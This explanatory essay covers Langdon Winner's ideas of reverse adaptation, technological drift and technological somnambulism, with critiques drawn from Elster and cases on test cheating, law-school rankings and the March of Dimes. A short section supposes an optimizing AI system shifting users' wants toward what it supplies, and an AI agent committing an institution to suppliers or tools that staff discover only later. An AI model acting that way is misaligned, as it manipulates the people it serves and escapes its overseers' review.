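# Reverse adaptation, technological drift and technological somnambulism

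## What did Langdon Winner mean by the three terms?

Reverse adaptation, technological drift and technological somnambulism are three ways technology escapes deliberate human direction. In reverse adaptation, people adjust their ends to match the character of the available technical means. Technological drift is the accumulation of consequences that no person or institution chose or foresaw as a whole. In technological somnambulism, or sleepwalking, people adopt technologies that remake the conditions of life without examining what they are agreeing to.

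The American political theorist Langdon Winner set out all three terms. According to Monoskop's wiki entry *Langdon Winner*, he was born in 1944, took his degrees in political science at Berkeley and later held a chair at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. In the preface to *Autonomous Technology* (1977), he traces his subject to a speech he heard at Berkeley in December 1964, in which the speaker urged students to put their bodies upon the gears of an odious machine. The book examines the belief that technology has got out of control and follows its own course, which Winner calls bizarre on its surface but finds throughout modern literature. He discusses drift in the second chapter, on technological change, and reverse adaptation in the fifth and sixth, on how technical systems order a society. He wrote about somnambulism later, in the essay *Technologies as Forms of Life* (1983), which he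 reprinted as the first chapter of *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986).

Winner uses "technology" to mean more than machines. *Autonomous Technology* distinguishes apparatus (tools, instruments, machines), technique (skills, methods, routines), organization (factories, bureaucracies, armies) and the networks that join people and apparatus over great distances. A large technical system such as an electricity grid contains all four, and its staff are part of it. So when Winner writes that a system reshapes human purposes, the system he means includes both equipment and people, and it matters a good deal which of them does the reshaping.

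### The tool-use model

All three terms describe departures from an ordinary picture of how people relate to their tools. On page 228 of *Autonomous Technology* Winner breaks that picture into steps:

1. A person starts with an end already in mind.
2. The person decides on an instrument for reaching it, usually after weighing two or more alternatives.
3. The person uses the instrument in the established way.
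4. The person gets certain results and judges them by the original end.

Someone who needs to get to work compares the bus, a bicycle and a car, buys the car, drives it, and checks whether it gets them there on time. This model rests on beliefs that Winner regards as perfectly reasonable on their face: people understand what they have made, they control it, and it is neutral, so any good or harm comes from the user. For example, a person can use the same knife to slice bread or to stab someone.

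Winner thinks the model describes one possible relation between ends and means, the one our culture approves of, but that in practice it has become the exception. His main reason is that hardly anyone now has access to the whole process from purpose to result. Most people join at a single point. Consumers, for instance, join only at the last step, and Winner prefers to call their part "utilization" because they have no say over the goals, the design or the choice among alternatives. The commuter chose a car from a showroom but did not choose the road network, the engine or the oil supply. Winner mentions on page 252 that one could check how much of the federal budget or of consumer spending follows each pattern, but he says that such tests are not his purpose, so he supports his claim that the model has become the exception with argument and examples.

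### Where each idea breaks the model

Reverse adaptation, which Winner defines on page 229 as "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means", damages the first step. Five pages later he gives the example of the car: the desire to move about becomes the desire to possess an automobile. The fourth step then no longer works as a check, because a person who judges the car by an end already adjusted to fit it will find that the car does well.

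He describes the process in both individuals and large organizations. Individuals apply the standards of technical work, such as efficiency, speed and precise measurement, to parts of life where they would once have seemed out of place. His example is the popularity of speed-reading courses, which treat a book as information to take in at so many words per minute. Large organizations reshape their markets, their regulators and the public's needs to suit what they can supply. Winner sorts this behavior into five patterns.

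Reverse adaptation in the full sense requires evidence that the end itself has changed, which is harder to get than evidence that options have narrowed. A commuter in a place built for cars may want a car only as a means of getting to work. If they would happily switch to a good train, their end hasn't changed. The case for a changed end is stronger for a person who would turn the train down, or for a town that has come to define mobility as the average speed of its traffic.

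Technological drift breaks the fourth step. Winner writes on pages 88 and 89 that people develop many technologies, each under a narrow range of considerations, and these then interact in ways nobody anticipated. Everyone formally remains a user in control of a tool, but this helps them little because the tools do far more than anyone intended. Each driver can judge the car by its original purpose and call it a success, while the drivers together fill the city with traffic and the car changes how families live. No single driver's assessment covers these combined effects. Winner also counts as drift some effects that people could easily have foreseen, such as urban noise, but nobody limited them and they accumulated. On page 99 he remarks that our name for following these "accumulated unanticipated consequences" is progress.

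Somnambulism concerns the second step, the weighing of alternatives. Winner writes that people judge a new device only by whether it meets a need, beats its predecessor, turns a profit or saves trouble. They do not consider what it will do to the conditions of life. He compares the result to a series of social contracts whose terms people learn only after signing. His illustration is again the car. A man driving down a street sees his neighbor on foot and wants to invite him to dinner. He honks, which startles the neighbor, and shouts across the traffic. The neighbor cannot make out the words, another driver honks from behind, and the man has to move on. People who bought cars were not deciding how neighbors would greet each other, or whether walking should look suspicious. Yet Winner cites a case that reached the U.S. Supreme Court because police in San Diego kept arresting a man who liked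 to take long walks at night. By the time such changes are visible, the technology has become what Winner calls a form of life, and doing without it is hard to imagine.

Drift and somnambulism are easy to confuse because both end in results that nobody wanted in advance. Drift describes the outcome, while somnambulism describes and criticizes the people who adopt the technology. A society could debate a technology for years and still drift, because some consequences are impossible to foresee. It could also sleepwalk into adopting a technology that proves harmless.

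### The technological imperative

*Autonomous Technology* also uses the idea of a technological imperative to explain how a single choice grows into a system. Once people have chosen a means, they must also supply everything it needs to work. Winner says on page 100 that the point "has nothing to do with any occult force". Some of the requirements are instrumental, since machines need other machines, trained operators and an organization to run them. Others are economic, and they can create scarcity where there was none. For example, there was no shortage of hearts before surgeons could transplant them.

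A car requires manufacture, repair, fuel supply and highways, and Winner says these are only a few of thousands of requirements. The obligation to meet them grows stronger as people come to depend on the device. A society that runs its homes on electricity must build the power plants, and anyone who objects looks malicious or mad. Winner admits that much the same logic applies outside technology, for example to having a child. He finds technology distinctive because its requirements are more routinized and more extensive, and because people often do not know them when they choose, so that "even the most clear-sighted choices may be blind ones."

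The imperative also connects drift with reverse adaptation. In a hypothetical town, residents might take to cars because cars are faster. Cars need paved roads, filling stations and parking, and the town provides each for a sensible reason. People then build houses where only a car can reach them, shops follow, and the bus loses its passengers. This is drift, because nobody ever approved the town that results. Reverse adaptation follows when the residents, who now cannot live there without a car, change their ends to fit the means. They come to think of a good neighborhood as one with easy parking, and the council counts a faster road as an improvement in itself. Winner never tells the story in this order, but he describes both parts. He argues that the imperative pushes a society along paths it did not select (page 104), and that the desire for mobility turns into a practical need to keep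 the whole transport system in working order (page 234).

### Forerunners

Winner acknowledges that he took much of this from others. He names *The Technological Society*, by the French sociologist Jacques Ellul, as the starting point of his inquiry. Ellul believed that *la technique*, the totality of rational methods in every field of activity, had become autonomous and now followed its own laws. In a book excerpt, Mars Hill Audio pairs reverse adaptation with a similar idea from the sociologist Robert K. Merton, that technique "turns means into ends", so that know-how takes on an ultimate value. Winner also drew on the economist John Kenneth Galbraith's argument that modern industry, because of its long lead times, heavy capital and need for planning, grows unresponsive to any ends except its own survival and growth.

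Winner's idea of technological drift draws on the political philosopher Hannah Arendt. She held that every action sets off a chain of reactions, so nobody can foretell where it will end, and that in modern times scientists do most of the acting. Winner adds that the insight is far older and quotes the Athenian statesman Solon, who made a similar point. The media theorist Marshall McLuhan had used the word "somnambulism" in *Understanding Media* (1964) for the comfortable opinion that a technology is good or bad only according to its use. Winner credits McLuhan and Ellul with making people notice techniques so familiar that they had become almost invisible.

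### What Winner denies

Ellul often writes as if technique pursues, advocates and refuses things, and readers have taken Winner to believe that machines have wills. Winner guards against this reading at several points in *Autonomous Technology*. He writes on page 227 that nobody in the literature has claimed that technical means have become detached from human wants. Even in Ellul's account, people desire, think and decide at each stage. By a crisis of steering, Winner means that the relation between driver and car is troubled, and sometimes different from the one the tool-use model would suggest, not that the driver's seat is empty. He also accepts that people choose and direct many changes, and on page 105 he invites readers to send him a list of voluntary ones, with which he will gladly agree.

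In its strong form, technological determinism holds that a society's technical base is the fundamental condition of all its social patterns and that changes in technology are the most important source of social change. Winner objects in 1977 that nobody can isolate a single cause like this, and that technologies are themselves shaped by the societies that make them. He still takes the question seriously because he thinks most people adapt to technical conditions far more often than they choose them. In the later essay, he replaces the term "determinism" with "somnambulism", arguing that determinism is "much too strong" and does little justice to the real choices that arise along the way. The new term allows people to be held responsible for sleeping through the process, which would make no sense if the process were inevitable.

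These denials leave Winner open to an objection. If people are present at every step, an opponent can say that "technology out of control" is a misleading name for some people's control over others. Seymour Melman, a critic of military spending whom Winner quotes, argued that men may be captives, "but only of other men." Winner concedes that such criticism makes a great deal of sense. He replies that the usual ways of talking about power obscure certain questions, a modest claim that probably fits his evidence.

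### From figure of speech to literal mechanism

In his chapter on large systems, Winner describes them as deciding, seeking missions and discovering crises, but he reminds readers on page 242 that a system is an aggregate "with human beings fully present". He treats the old image of the living machine in the same way. In 1835 Edgar Allan Poe saw a famous mechanical chess player and correctly deduced that a man was inside it. Winner concludes from a century and a half of such stories that the life in the machine is human life, which people have transferred there. Karl Marx also found a human master behind the factory machinery, the capitalist. Ellul and Herbert Marcuse thought this master had become redundant, since anyone in charge would have to make the same decisions. Ellul even wrote that a person who can only pick the most efficient technique is not choosing at all, and that a machine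 could do the same. He meant this as a reproach to people, but it can now also be read literally, because institutions can hand some of their decisions to software.

Engineers build or train an optimizing system to choose the actions that score highest on an objective, which is the quantity they want it to increase. What people care about is often hard to measure, so the objective usually relies on a proxy measure, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. A route planner, for example, might use travel time as a proxy for a good journey. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward for each result, and adjusts itself to make well-rewarded actions more likely, without anyone having to list those actions. An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps and chooses each step itself, often with tools such as a web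 browser, an email account or the ability to run code.

A statement such as "the car changed what we want" can be read in three ways. It may be a figure of speech, like saying that a sports car longs for an open road. It may describe a pattern carried by people, a real effect that dealers, road engineers, councilors and commuters produce by acting in their roles. Or it may describe a literal mechanism, in which the operation of AI systems itself produces the effect without anyone needing to intend it or carry it out, although people still build the system, pay for it and choose its objective. One rough test is to imagine that everyone whose job is to bring about the effect stops doing so. A pattern carried by people would end, while a literal mechanism would continue until somebody switched it off. By this test, nearly everything Winner describes in his two books is a pattern carried by people,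 though he often words it as a figure of speech.

Reverse adaptation would become literal if a system changed what its users want, or what an institution aims at, just by optimizing its objective. Suppose a company uses reinforcement learning to train a travel app to increase the number of completed car trips. If the training happens to favor messages that make people like driving more, their wants will shift toward what the app can supply, even though no marketing department planned it.

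Technological drift in the literal sense requires several systems acting at once. For example, rival taxi fleets might use pricing and dispatch programs that react to one another all day, each optimizing for its own objective, until fares and service across the city settle into a pattern that none of the companies chose. People also produce outcomes that nobody chose, but the new part would be that no person made the individual moves either.

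Of the three terms, somnambulism fits software least well. Winner uses it for people's failure to examine a choice, so a program cannot sleepwalk in his sense. But software could remove the occasion for people to examine the choice. An agent that selects a supplier, installs a new tool or rewrites a procedure as part of a larger task has in effect signed a contract on the institution's behalf, and staff may learn of the contract only when its terms affect them.

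## How does a technical system come to shape the ends it was built to serve?

Most of Winner's political argument depends on his account of reverse adaptation in large organizations. That account is easier to criticize than his account of individuals, because he often writes as if systems had needs and made plans.

### How people take on the standards of their tools

Winner traces the spread of technical standards to the workplace. He defines efficiency as maximum output per unit of input and does not object to it on an assembly line. But he argues that people who work under such standards all day come to apply them to leisure, learning and conversation. Speed-readers, for example, give up the slow reading that Friedrich Nietzsche recommended, in which readers take a walk to think over what they have found. Merton describes a similar loss in a passage that Mars Hill Audio quotes. He writes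 that technology "transforms ends into means", so that people value something they once prized for itself only if it helps them achieve something else.

Winner does not think this spread is inevitable, since people could try to keep the two parts of life separate, but he finds it hard to see how they would manage it in the long run. He draws two explanations from earlier writers. Kenneth Keniston, who studied alienated young people, argued that modern society trains problem-solving and self-control so intensively that they come to dominate the personality and crowd out play and fantasy. Ellul looked at how institutions make choices. He argued that people assume they already know what they mean by happiness or justice, so they stop discussing such ends and concentrate on finding the best technique. A hospital committee choosing between two scanners, for example, can quickly compare their price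 and speed, but no member is responsible for asking what the hospital should be trying to do.

People also come to define general ends by particular instruments. The desire to move about becomes a desire for a car, the need to communicate becomes a need for telephone service, and the need to eat becomes a need for a refrigerator, a stove and a convenient supermarket. Anyone who wants the product then has a stake in the whole network behind it. Winner remarks that he votes for Consolidated Edison, New York's electricity company, and all its interconnections every time he switches on his electric typewriter. "Vote" is too strong, since a person can type all day and still campaign against a new power line, but the typist depends on the grid and so has a reason to want it to keep working.

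Measurement can complete the change. People need to know how well their means are working, but every method of measuring misses some things. Winner's example is the American college entrance test, which could record only what students marked in pencil on an answer sheet. Students spent much of their last school year practicing for it, and one testing official reported that teachers had warned schools would stop valuing writing if the test left it out. A school that judges its teaching by test scores may never notice this loss, because its scores could be higher than ever.

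### From size to control over ends

Winner's hypothesis about large systems, on page 238, is that past a certain level of technical development a society can no longer afford to let people set purposes freely and insist on them. He spreads the argument over several pages, and it comes down to six steps:

1. Engineers and firms link components that once worked separately into large networks, which can do far more than the parts could.
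2. The parts of a network then depend on one another, and so do whole networks. Factories need electricity, power stations need fuel, and fuel needs transport.
3. Depending on others pays only if the people running the system can count on them. Anything outside their control might fail and stop the rest, so they try to bring it inside.
4. Control on this scale requires planning, because the equipment costs a great deal and takes years to build.
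5. A plan assumes some purpose, such as meeting a certain demand for electricity. If voters, customers or legislators can change that purpose on their own, they threaten the plan in the same way as an unreliable supplier.
6. The people running the system therefore have a reason to treat purposes as they treat fuel or labor, as something to secure in advance.

Suppose an electric utility orders a power station that will take eight years to build and thirty to pay off. In the fifth year, households start to insulate their homes and use less power. By the tool-use model this is good news, since people can keep warm with less electricity and the utility can build less. But it is a disaster for managers with a half-built station and a large debt, so they have a strong reason to persuade people to find new uses for electricity.

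People who act this way can still regard themselves as rational if they take rationality to mean putting technical parts into effective order, since bringing the ends into the plan is then simply thorough. Winner says that if rationality instead means fitting means to ends, a system that controls its own ends is the most flagrant violation of it. The planners can also make a strong public argument that if large systems could not plan, many enterprises would fail and society would have to move to a different sort of technology. Most people would call that going backward, and they suspect critics of large systems of wanting to return to the Stone Age.

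The argument is weakest where it moves from reliability to control. A hospital needs electricity, but it protects itself by installing a generator rather than trying to take over the utility. The utility could build smaller stations or pay for better forecasts without trying to change its customers' purposes. Winner's wording allows for this, since he writes that independent purposes "can" become an obstacle and says on page 251 that the patterns he describes are not universal. The six steps show why people in charge of a large system would want to influence its ends, but whether they try and succeed depends on what else they could do and on who can stop them.

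### The five patterns

Winner lists five forms that reverse adaptation takes in large systems. He makes "the system" the subject of each, although in his examples executives, lobbyists, engineers and officials do the work.

Winner begins with control of markets. In classical economics, customers decide through their purchases what firms produce and at what price. Winner takes from Galbraith three ways in which large firms avoid this control. A firm can buy its supplier or its sales outlets, which turns a bargain into an internal transfer. It can use its size to dictate prices to smaller firms. It can also sign long contracts that fix amounts and prices in advance, and the most stable of these are with governments. Winner concludes that only the nostalgic still expect the market to control large systems. This conclusion goes too far, because General Motors, one of Galbraith's examples, lost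 so many customers that it went bankrupt in 2009. The federal government then rescued it, however, which is closer to what Winner would have expected.

Organizations also gain influence over the political bodies that regulate them. Winner cites the history of the railroads, oil companies, food and drug producers and public utilities, and says nobody is surprised that Standard Oil spends millions to fight antipollution laws. He thinks the best examples are public agencies such as the Army Corps of Engineers, which in his view can set its own terms. The Corps has no shareholders, so private profit cannot fully explain this kind of influence.

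An organization that has achieved its purpose can look for a new mission. Winner mentions NASA after the Moon landings, but his clearest case is military aircraft. The nation may not need a new bomber, but the aerospace firms need the contract and cities such as Los Angeles and Seattle need the firms, and "therefore the nation needs the aircraft." From such cases, he hypothesizes that if people consider a system important to society, and a new purpose is crucial to the system's survival, they will support that purpose whatever its objective value.

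Advertisers and product designers can shape the public's needs directly, so that people want what existing factories are best able to make. When growth slows, the staff of a large system can also find a crisis that requires expanding the system. Winner does not accuse them of lying, but they know more about their operations than anyone else and choose which figures to publicize. The crisis may be a threat. The Department of Defense, he writes, can always produce intelligence of a "gap" if Congress loses interest in new weapons, and this works best when military planners on two continents can each point to the other. The crisis may also be a shortage, such as those of natural gas, petroleum and electricity in the 1970s. Outsiders can see that supply is short, but they usually lack the information to ask what kind of shortage it is or what alternatives exist.

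Some of these patterns leave people's ends unchanged. When a firm dictates prices or captures its regulator, a customer may still want a cheap, safe car and be unable to buy one. The search for a mission, the promotion of needs and the discovery of a crisis come closer to Winner's definition of reverse adaptation.

### The power companies

Winner finds the patterns most interesting in combination, and he considers one combination particularly ironic. Power companies were spending millions to advertise luxury appliances that used a lot of electricity while warning of the perils of an energy crisis. He calls such cases "double reverse adaptations" (p. 250).

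A power company's advertising and its warnings of shortage could support each other. A company with spare capacity advertises electric heaters and clothes dryers. Households buy them, arrange their homes around them and use more power. As demand nears the limit of what the company can generate, it announces a shortage. By now the shortage is real, since the lights will go out if demand keeps rising and nobody builds anything, so regulators approve a new power station. When the station opens, the company again has capacity to sell. Nobody has to lie, and each step looks sensible to the people taking it. The company began by trying to supply the power households wanted, but now it aims to keep demand and capacity growing together.

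Winner describes the case in one sentence and names no company, and other explanations are possible. A company's advertising and planning departments may have failed to talk to each other. Or a company may have promoted appliances that run at night, when its stations stand idle, which would raise sales without bringing a shortage closer. To decide between these explanations, one would want to know which appliances the companies promoted and whether they stopped when power began to run short. If they kept encouraging people to use more electricity at the busiest hours while asking for new stations, Winner's reading would be hard to avoid.

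### Needs that are real but not autonomous

Winner argues that when a person says he absolutely must have an automatic garage door opener, the need is as real to him as any other. He rejects the idea that such needs are false consciousness, which is how some Marxists had explained workers' enthusiasm for consumer goods (p. 248). He calls the need real but not autonomous, because a large system outside the person helped to produce it, and did so to suit what the system could supply.

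The customers are not necessarily worse off, and Winner says he sees nothing inherently wrong with reverse adaptation. He thinks people who expect technology to follow the tool-use model will misunderstand what is happening around them.

Winner considers the objection that no need is autonomous in this sense, since people have always wanted some variant of what their society offered. He accepts this but replies that the conscious, planned stimulation of needs is much greater now than in any earlier period. His reply makes autonomy a matter of degree, and he offers no way to measure it.

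A better test might be whether the underlying want existed before the supplier influenced it. A patient's need for an antibiotic depends on a large industry, but the patient would want the infection cured anyway. Winner's example of extra-dry deodorant is different if the advertisement created the wish to be extra dry. Winner describes people who try to change what others want, whereas an AI system might do so without anyone intending it.

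### Why Winner expects no single technical state

Much of the argument that size leads to planning comes from Ellul, but Winner disagrees with him about the outcome. Ellul predicted that separate systems would join together until the state coordinated them all. In his example, engineers want to connect independent electricity grids because keeping them separate wastes money and causes practical difficulties. He argued that the same pressure then applies between whole industries, and that only the state can plan for all of them at once. It does so through a small elite of technicians, whose work the average person cannot follow, let alone influence.

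Winner complains that writers on this subject seldom explain what they mean by centralization. He finds three claims in their work: that a few systems come to control production in each field, that control inside each system runs outward from a center, and that the state ends up controlling every system. Organization researchers had attacked the idea of central control and found that departments often use the information they hold to thwart headquarters. Winner is skeptical of this, since most influential organizations are still hierarchies and try to make the hierarchy succeed. He himself disputes the claim about the state.

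Winner argues that before all systems can merge into one, there has to be a stage with several very large systems, each run by people who have learned to protect their plans from outside purposes. These people would see a central state as one more source of outside purposes, and they would have the inclination and the power to resist it. They may ask the state for money, favorable laws and rights of way, but they do not necessarily give up control in return. Winner concludes that governance runs from the large systems to the state (p. 261). His argument is neat because the wish for control that leads Ellul to expect one great merger also gives the managers of each system a reason to oppose it. However, the Soviet Union is an awkward case for him, because one state owned the industries there and planned for them all.

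Because of this disagreement, Winner also uses "technocracy" differently from its usual meaning of rule by technical experts. He means a condition in which maintaining and expanding existing systems sets the political agenda, whoever holds office. In this sense, a senator with no technical training takes part in technocracy when she votes for a bomber because it brings jobs to her state.

### Can a system have needs?

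Winner writes that a consumer's need arises in large part because a large system "needed that need to be needed." This is a functional explanation, which accounts for a thing by its useful effects. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster spent years attacking such explanations by Marxists and sociologists, and his criticism applies to Winner as well. Functional explanations often work in biology. Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, and natural selection supplies the link, since animals with better hearts left more offspring. But Elster held that functional analysis "has no place in the social sciences", as the blog post *"Marxism, Functionalism and Game Theory" by Jon Elster* (2012) quotes him, because society has nothing comparable to natural selection. The blogger replies that ideas and practices might compete and spread by a similar process. This would not help Winner much,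 since a country has one space agency and only a handful of aircraft makers, too few for selection to have much effect.

Elster accepts that institutions often have effects that benefit a dominant group or structure without anyone intending or noticing it. He objects when someone goes on to say that the benefit explains why the institution exists. A war scare helps a defense department to get money, for instance, but it does not follow that the scare arose because it helped. Ylikoski (2001), in *Understanding Interests and Causal Explanation*, quotes the five conditions that Elster laid down for explaining a practice X by its function Y for a group Z:

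1. Y is an effect of X.
2. Y benefits Z.
3. The people who produce X do not intend Y.
4. The people in Z do not recognize Y, or at least do not recognize that X causes it.
5. Y maintains X through a causal feedback loop that passes through Z.

Elster thinks most functional explanations fail because the people who offer them assume a feedback loop without showing that it exists. According to a review of his *Making Sense of Marx* in The New York Review of Books, he wants an account of how individuals' choices produce the effect. Winner does not always give such an account. He criticizes systems theorists for defining conflict as a dysfunction (p. 223), but later writes that people's purposes can become "dysfunctional to a system" (p. 241).

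Several of the patterns, though, can be explained by people's plans instead of the system's needs. Utility managers advertise dryers because they expect to sell more power, and oil executives lobby because they expect weaker laws. Ylikoski calls explanations that cite anticipated effects "intentional". He reserves "functional" for cases in which the actual effects of a practice keep it going.

Winner's bomber is a case of this kind. A contract creates jobs, the jobs make a city dependent on the manufacturer, and the city's representatives vote for the next contract. Everyone involved knows this, so the case fails Elster's third and fourth conditions, but Ylikoski argues that those conditions are unnecessary. In an example he takes from the political scientist Morris Fiorina, federal agencies grow, so voters have more dealings with them and ask their member of Congress for help. Members who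 help win votes and tend to stay in office. Because this work takes up their time, they leave more decisions to the agencies, which grow further. Ylikoski says that this loop, if it exists, works whether or not the members recognize it, and that if it doesn't exist, they can't improve their chances this way however hard they try. Similarly, a representative who sees why the bomber gets built, and dislikes it, still has to face voters who would lose their jobs.

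A loop does not even have to benefit anyone. The philosopher G. A. Cohen, whom Ylikoski quotes, imagined an air force devoted to suicide flights, which inspire reckless young people to enlist and fly more of them. Arthur Stinchcombe, the sociologist from whom Elster took the fifth condition, thought that many social and psychological processes could close such a loop. In a passage quoted in Eva Williams's seminar notes, *Sociology 915 Interrogations #9 Functional Explanation* (2004), he calls functional explanations a special case of causal ones, which researchers can test against the facts. Winner's theory can therefore meet Elster's demand, but only case by case, and Winner leaves the loop untraced in many of his examples.

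### Do owners and managers do the work?

Naming the people who make the plans answers Elster, but it strengthens Melman's objection that men are captives only of other men. Winner expects Marxists to raise the same objection and to say that he is describing only the footprints of a ruling class. *Autonomous Technology* responds by asking "What governs?" rather than "Who governs?", as the essay *Reframing Technocracy* points out. Winner claims that whoever is in control, whatever their class or motives, faces very strong pressure to take roughly the same steps (p. 264).

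Winner's main evidence is the Soviet Union. Lenin wanted workers to run industry, and he also wanted electrification and the Taylor system, an American method of analyzing and timing each movement a worker makes. He expected these aims to fit together. Winner judges that after more than half a century, the Soviet Union had done remarkably well in production and military strength but had failed miserably to abolish classes or give workers control. Taking industry from its private owners had changed the basic pattern of life surprisingly little.

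This is good evidence against the view that private owners are responsible for the whole pattern. It is weaker evidence against blaming managers, because the Soviet state kept the engineers and specialists in their jobs. Winner notices this difficulty and wonders whether such people might become a new ruling class. He also mentions war, economic crisis and the leaders' personalities, and says it would be absurd to attribute everything to technology.

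A result that seems to come from a whole system may also have been chosen by someone within it. Elster describes scientists who apply for military money to do research they would have done anyway. The Department of Defense funds the projects it likes, and the country ends up with research that suits the military. No scientist intended this but, as Ylikoski points out, the department did. Attributing such a result to the system as a whole therefore requires first checking whether one office inside it intended the result.

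Winner reminds readers that a system is an aggregate that includes people, so his best reply is that the behavior he describes belongs to the aggregate. Similarly, a traffic jam can creep backward along a highway while every car in it moves forward. In a utility, each new manager inherits the debts, the forecasts and the half-built power station, and probably won promotion by helping the company to grow. A replacement is therefore likely to ask for much the same things.

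The reply is also compatible with much of Elster's thinking. Mandel (1989), in *How To Make No Sense of Marx*, quotes Elster's view that social explanation has three tiers, the first of which explains what causes people's desires and beliefs. A critic who says that managers pursue their interests skips this tier and takes the interests as given. Reverse adaptation is a claim about how the managers, and the public, came to want another power station.

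One could test the reply by keeping the same managers but changing their incentives. Suppose a regulator began to pay the utility for the energy its customers saved instead of the energy they bought. If the managers then started to advertise insulation, their characters were not the main cause of the earlier campaign for dryers. But the turbines and power lines would not have changed either, so the cause would seem to be a rule about money rather than the technology. Winner could answer that he defines technology to include organization, so the rule is part of the system. That answer protects his theory, but a definition this broad makes it hard to say what would count as evidence against the theory.

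## Has reverse adaptation been observed in institutions run by people?

Winner offered reverse adaptation as a hypothesis. On page 251 of *Autonomous Technology*, he predicted that it would become increasingly important in determining what people do and how they do it as large systems came to dominate modern life, but he did not test the prediction. Most of the relevant evidence comes from researchers studying other questions about school tests, university rankings or a medical charity. Their studies are useful because they record an institution's purpose before the change, which Winner's examples seldom do.

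It is hard to show that people's ends have changed, and not only their behavior. For example, a teacher who drills students for a test may think the test is foolish but fear the principal.

### Gaming a measure and coming to want it

Winner's example of measurement was the College Board's tests, which left out writing. The Board added a compulsory essay to its main test in 2005, made it optional in 2016 and dropped it in 2021. So the people who run a test can notice what it misses and add it, although in this case the Board later reversed the change.

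In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) calls the deeper change "value capture". He says it happens when a person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming, and their surroundings present them with an explicit version of some value, usually a simplified or quantified one. This version, unmodified, comes to dominate their reasoning in that area of life. His first example is two friends of a relative, who followed their Fitbits' goals throughout a European vacation. They refused to go to the opera because it offered too few steps, and they canceled dinners when they had not met their daily goals.

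People who merely game a measure, or who use it as a proxy and stay in control of it, keep their old ends. Nguyen imagines a person who counts steps for a few months, then asks whether they feel better and move more easily, and gives up the Fitbit if they don't. He also describes a less visible change that he calls application capture. An academic may still sincerely say that she cares about truth and understanding, while she judges each of her articles by its citations and writes the next one accordingly. Asking about her ends would not reveal the change, so a researcher has to look at decisions where the measure and the value would lead to different choices.

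Value capture is narrower than reverse adaptation because it involves a score, and Winner's commuter can come to want a car without any score. But value capture also changes a person's ends, or at least how they apply them, so a good example of it would also be a good example of reverse adaptation.

The most precise numbers come from Chicago, where in 1996 the public schools began to put a school on probation if fewer than 15 percent of its students reached national norms in reading, and to hold back students in certain grades who missed a minimum score. For *Rotten Apples* (2003), the economists Jacob and Levitt obtained the answers that students in grades three to seven had given to every question between 1993 and 2000. They looked for classrooms where scores jumped in one year and fell back in the next, and where the answer sheets also contained improbable patterns, such as a block of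 identical answers in the middle of the test. These two signs are largely unrelated when no one cheats. Jacob and Levitt used how often they coincided to estimate that a teacher or administrator had cheated on at least one test in 3.4 to 5.6 percent of classrooms each year.

In spring 2002 the school system let them check their method by retesting more than a hundred classrooms a few weeks after the regular exam, under conditions in which teachers could not interfere. The classrooms they most suspected had gained 28.8 points in reading over the previous year, twice the city average of 14.3. On the retest that gain shrank to 12.6. Classrooms with large gains but ordinary answer sheets did slightly better on the retest than on the exam.

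Cheating rose after 1996 in the weakest classrooms, where the new rules were most threatening. In a classroom one standard deviation below the average, each of the two rules raised the chance of cheating on a given test by roughly 0.4 to 0.65 percentage points, from a base of 1.1 percent. Classrooms with average or better students showed no increase. These teachers cheated more even though the city did not carry out its threat to replace the staff of any elementary school on probation during those years.

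This looks like gaming rather than reverse adaptation. If teachers had come to regard high scores as the purpose of teaching, some of those with strong students would presumably have cheated more too. A teacher who alters an answer sheet also knows that the student got the question wrong. According to The Chicago Reporter, an earlier version of the study found that cheating accounted for no more than 10 percent of the rise in the city's scores, although that version put the rate of cheating at only about 2 percent of classrooms. But cheating is the crudest response to a test, and these data cannot show whether honest teachers gradually changed their idea of a good year's work.

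The rankings of American law schools in the magazine *US News & World Report* come closer to what Winner had in mind. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder wrote about them in a 2007 article, *Rankings and Reactivity*, and later a book, *Engines of Anxiety*. As Nguyen retells their account, law schools once pursued different missions. Some trained corporate lawyers, some favored academic research, and others served poor communities nearby. Applicants had to research each school and think about what kind of lawyer to become. Once the magazine published a ranking, a school that focused on something outside the formula dropped in the list, and its donations and applications soon fell sharply. The grades and test scores of incoming students and the employment rate of graduates counted most. Most schools changed their admissions and teaching to suit the formula.

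Some schools manipulated their statistics, while others began to set or redefine their goals in terms of the rankings, according to *Law schools try to bend published rankings study finds* in the Spokane Journal of Business. The second response sounds like reverse adaptation, though Nguyen points out that administrators could have been responding to perverse incentives without changing their own values. He reserves the term "value capture" for the applicants, most of whom seemed to care about rank directly. They assumed that the aim was to get into the best school, and that the magazine had already established which school that was.

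For their evidence about applicants, Espeland and Sauder drew on online discussions among prospective students, and people who post about rankings probably care about them more than people who don't. Employers also read the rankings, so some applicants may have wanted a high rank only for the job it would bring, as Nguyen acknowledges.

Later events suggest that some administrators had kept their original goals. In November 2022 Yale Law School, which had ranked first for three decades, announced that it would stop supplying data to the magazine. Harvard did the same that day, and dozens of other schools followed over the next few months. Yale's dean complained that the formula discouraged schools from supporting careers in the public interest. A dean who had come to want only what the formula rewarded would have had no reason to say this, especially while ranked first. But withdrawing was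 less risky for Yale than for a school ranked ninetieth, and the magazine continued to rank the schools that withdrew, using public data.

A case where the measure carries no penalty would be better evidence that an institution's ends can change. Nguyen takes one from the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, who studied the United Nations' Human Development Index. The committee behind the index published it with a long report on how hard it is to measure quality of life, and warned that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and became deeply invested in their rank, although no money or other concrete reward depended on it. One objection is that prestige is also a reward. A loss of public interest in the index would distinguish the two explanations, because officials who wanted prestige would stop caring about their country's rank, while officials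 who had come to value the rank itself would not.

Nguyen restated his theory in a book, *The Score*. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), he sums it up as "the simplified version takes over." The evidence supports him fairly well for individuals, but for institutions it mostly shows people under pressure doing what the measure rewards, and it doesn't establish what they have come to want.

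### Organizations that outlived their purpose

Winner's pattern of mission-seeking is easier to observe, because an organization's purpose is often written down and sometimes plainly comes to an end.

Reverse adaptation happened at the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, which President Franklin Roosevelt founded in 1938 to fight polio. The foundation raised money through the March of Dimes and paid for Jonas Salk's work on the vaccine that the government licensed in 1955. Polio was then about to disappear, but the foundation still had a national network of local chapters. The sociologist David Sills studied its members in *The Volunteers* (1957) and expected the foundation to take up a new cause instead of dissolving. In 1958 it turned to birth defects, and it still exists as the March of Dimes.

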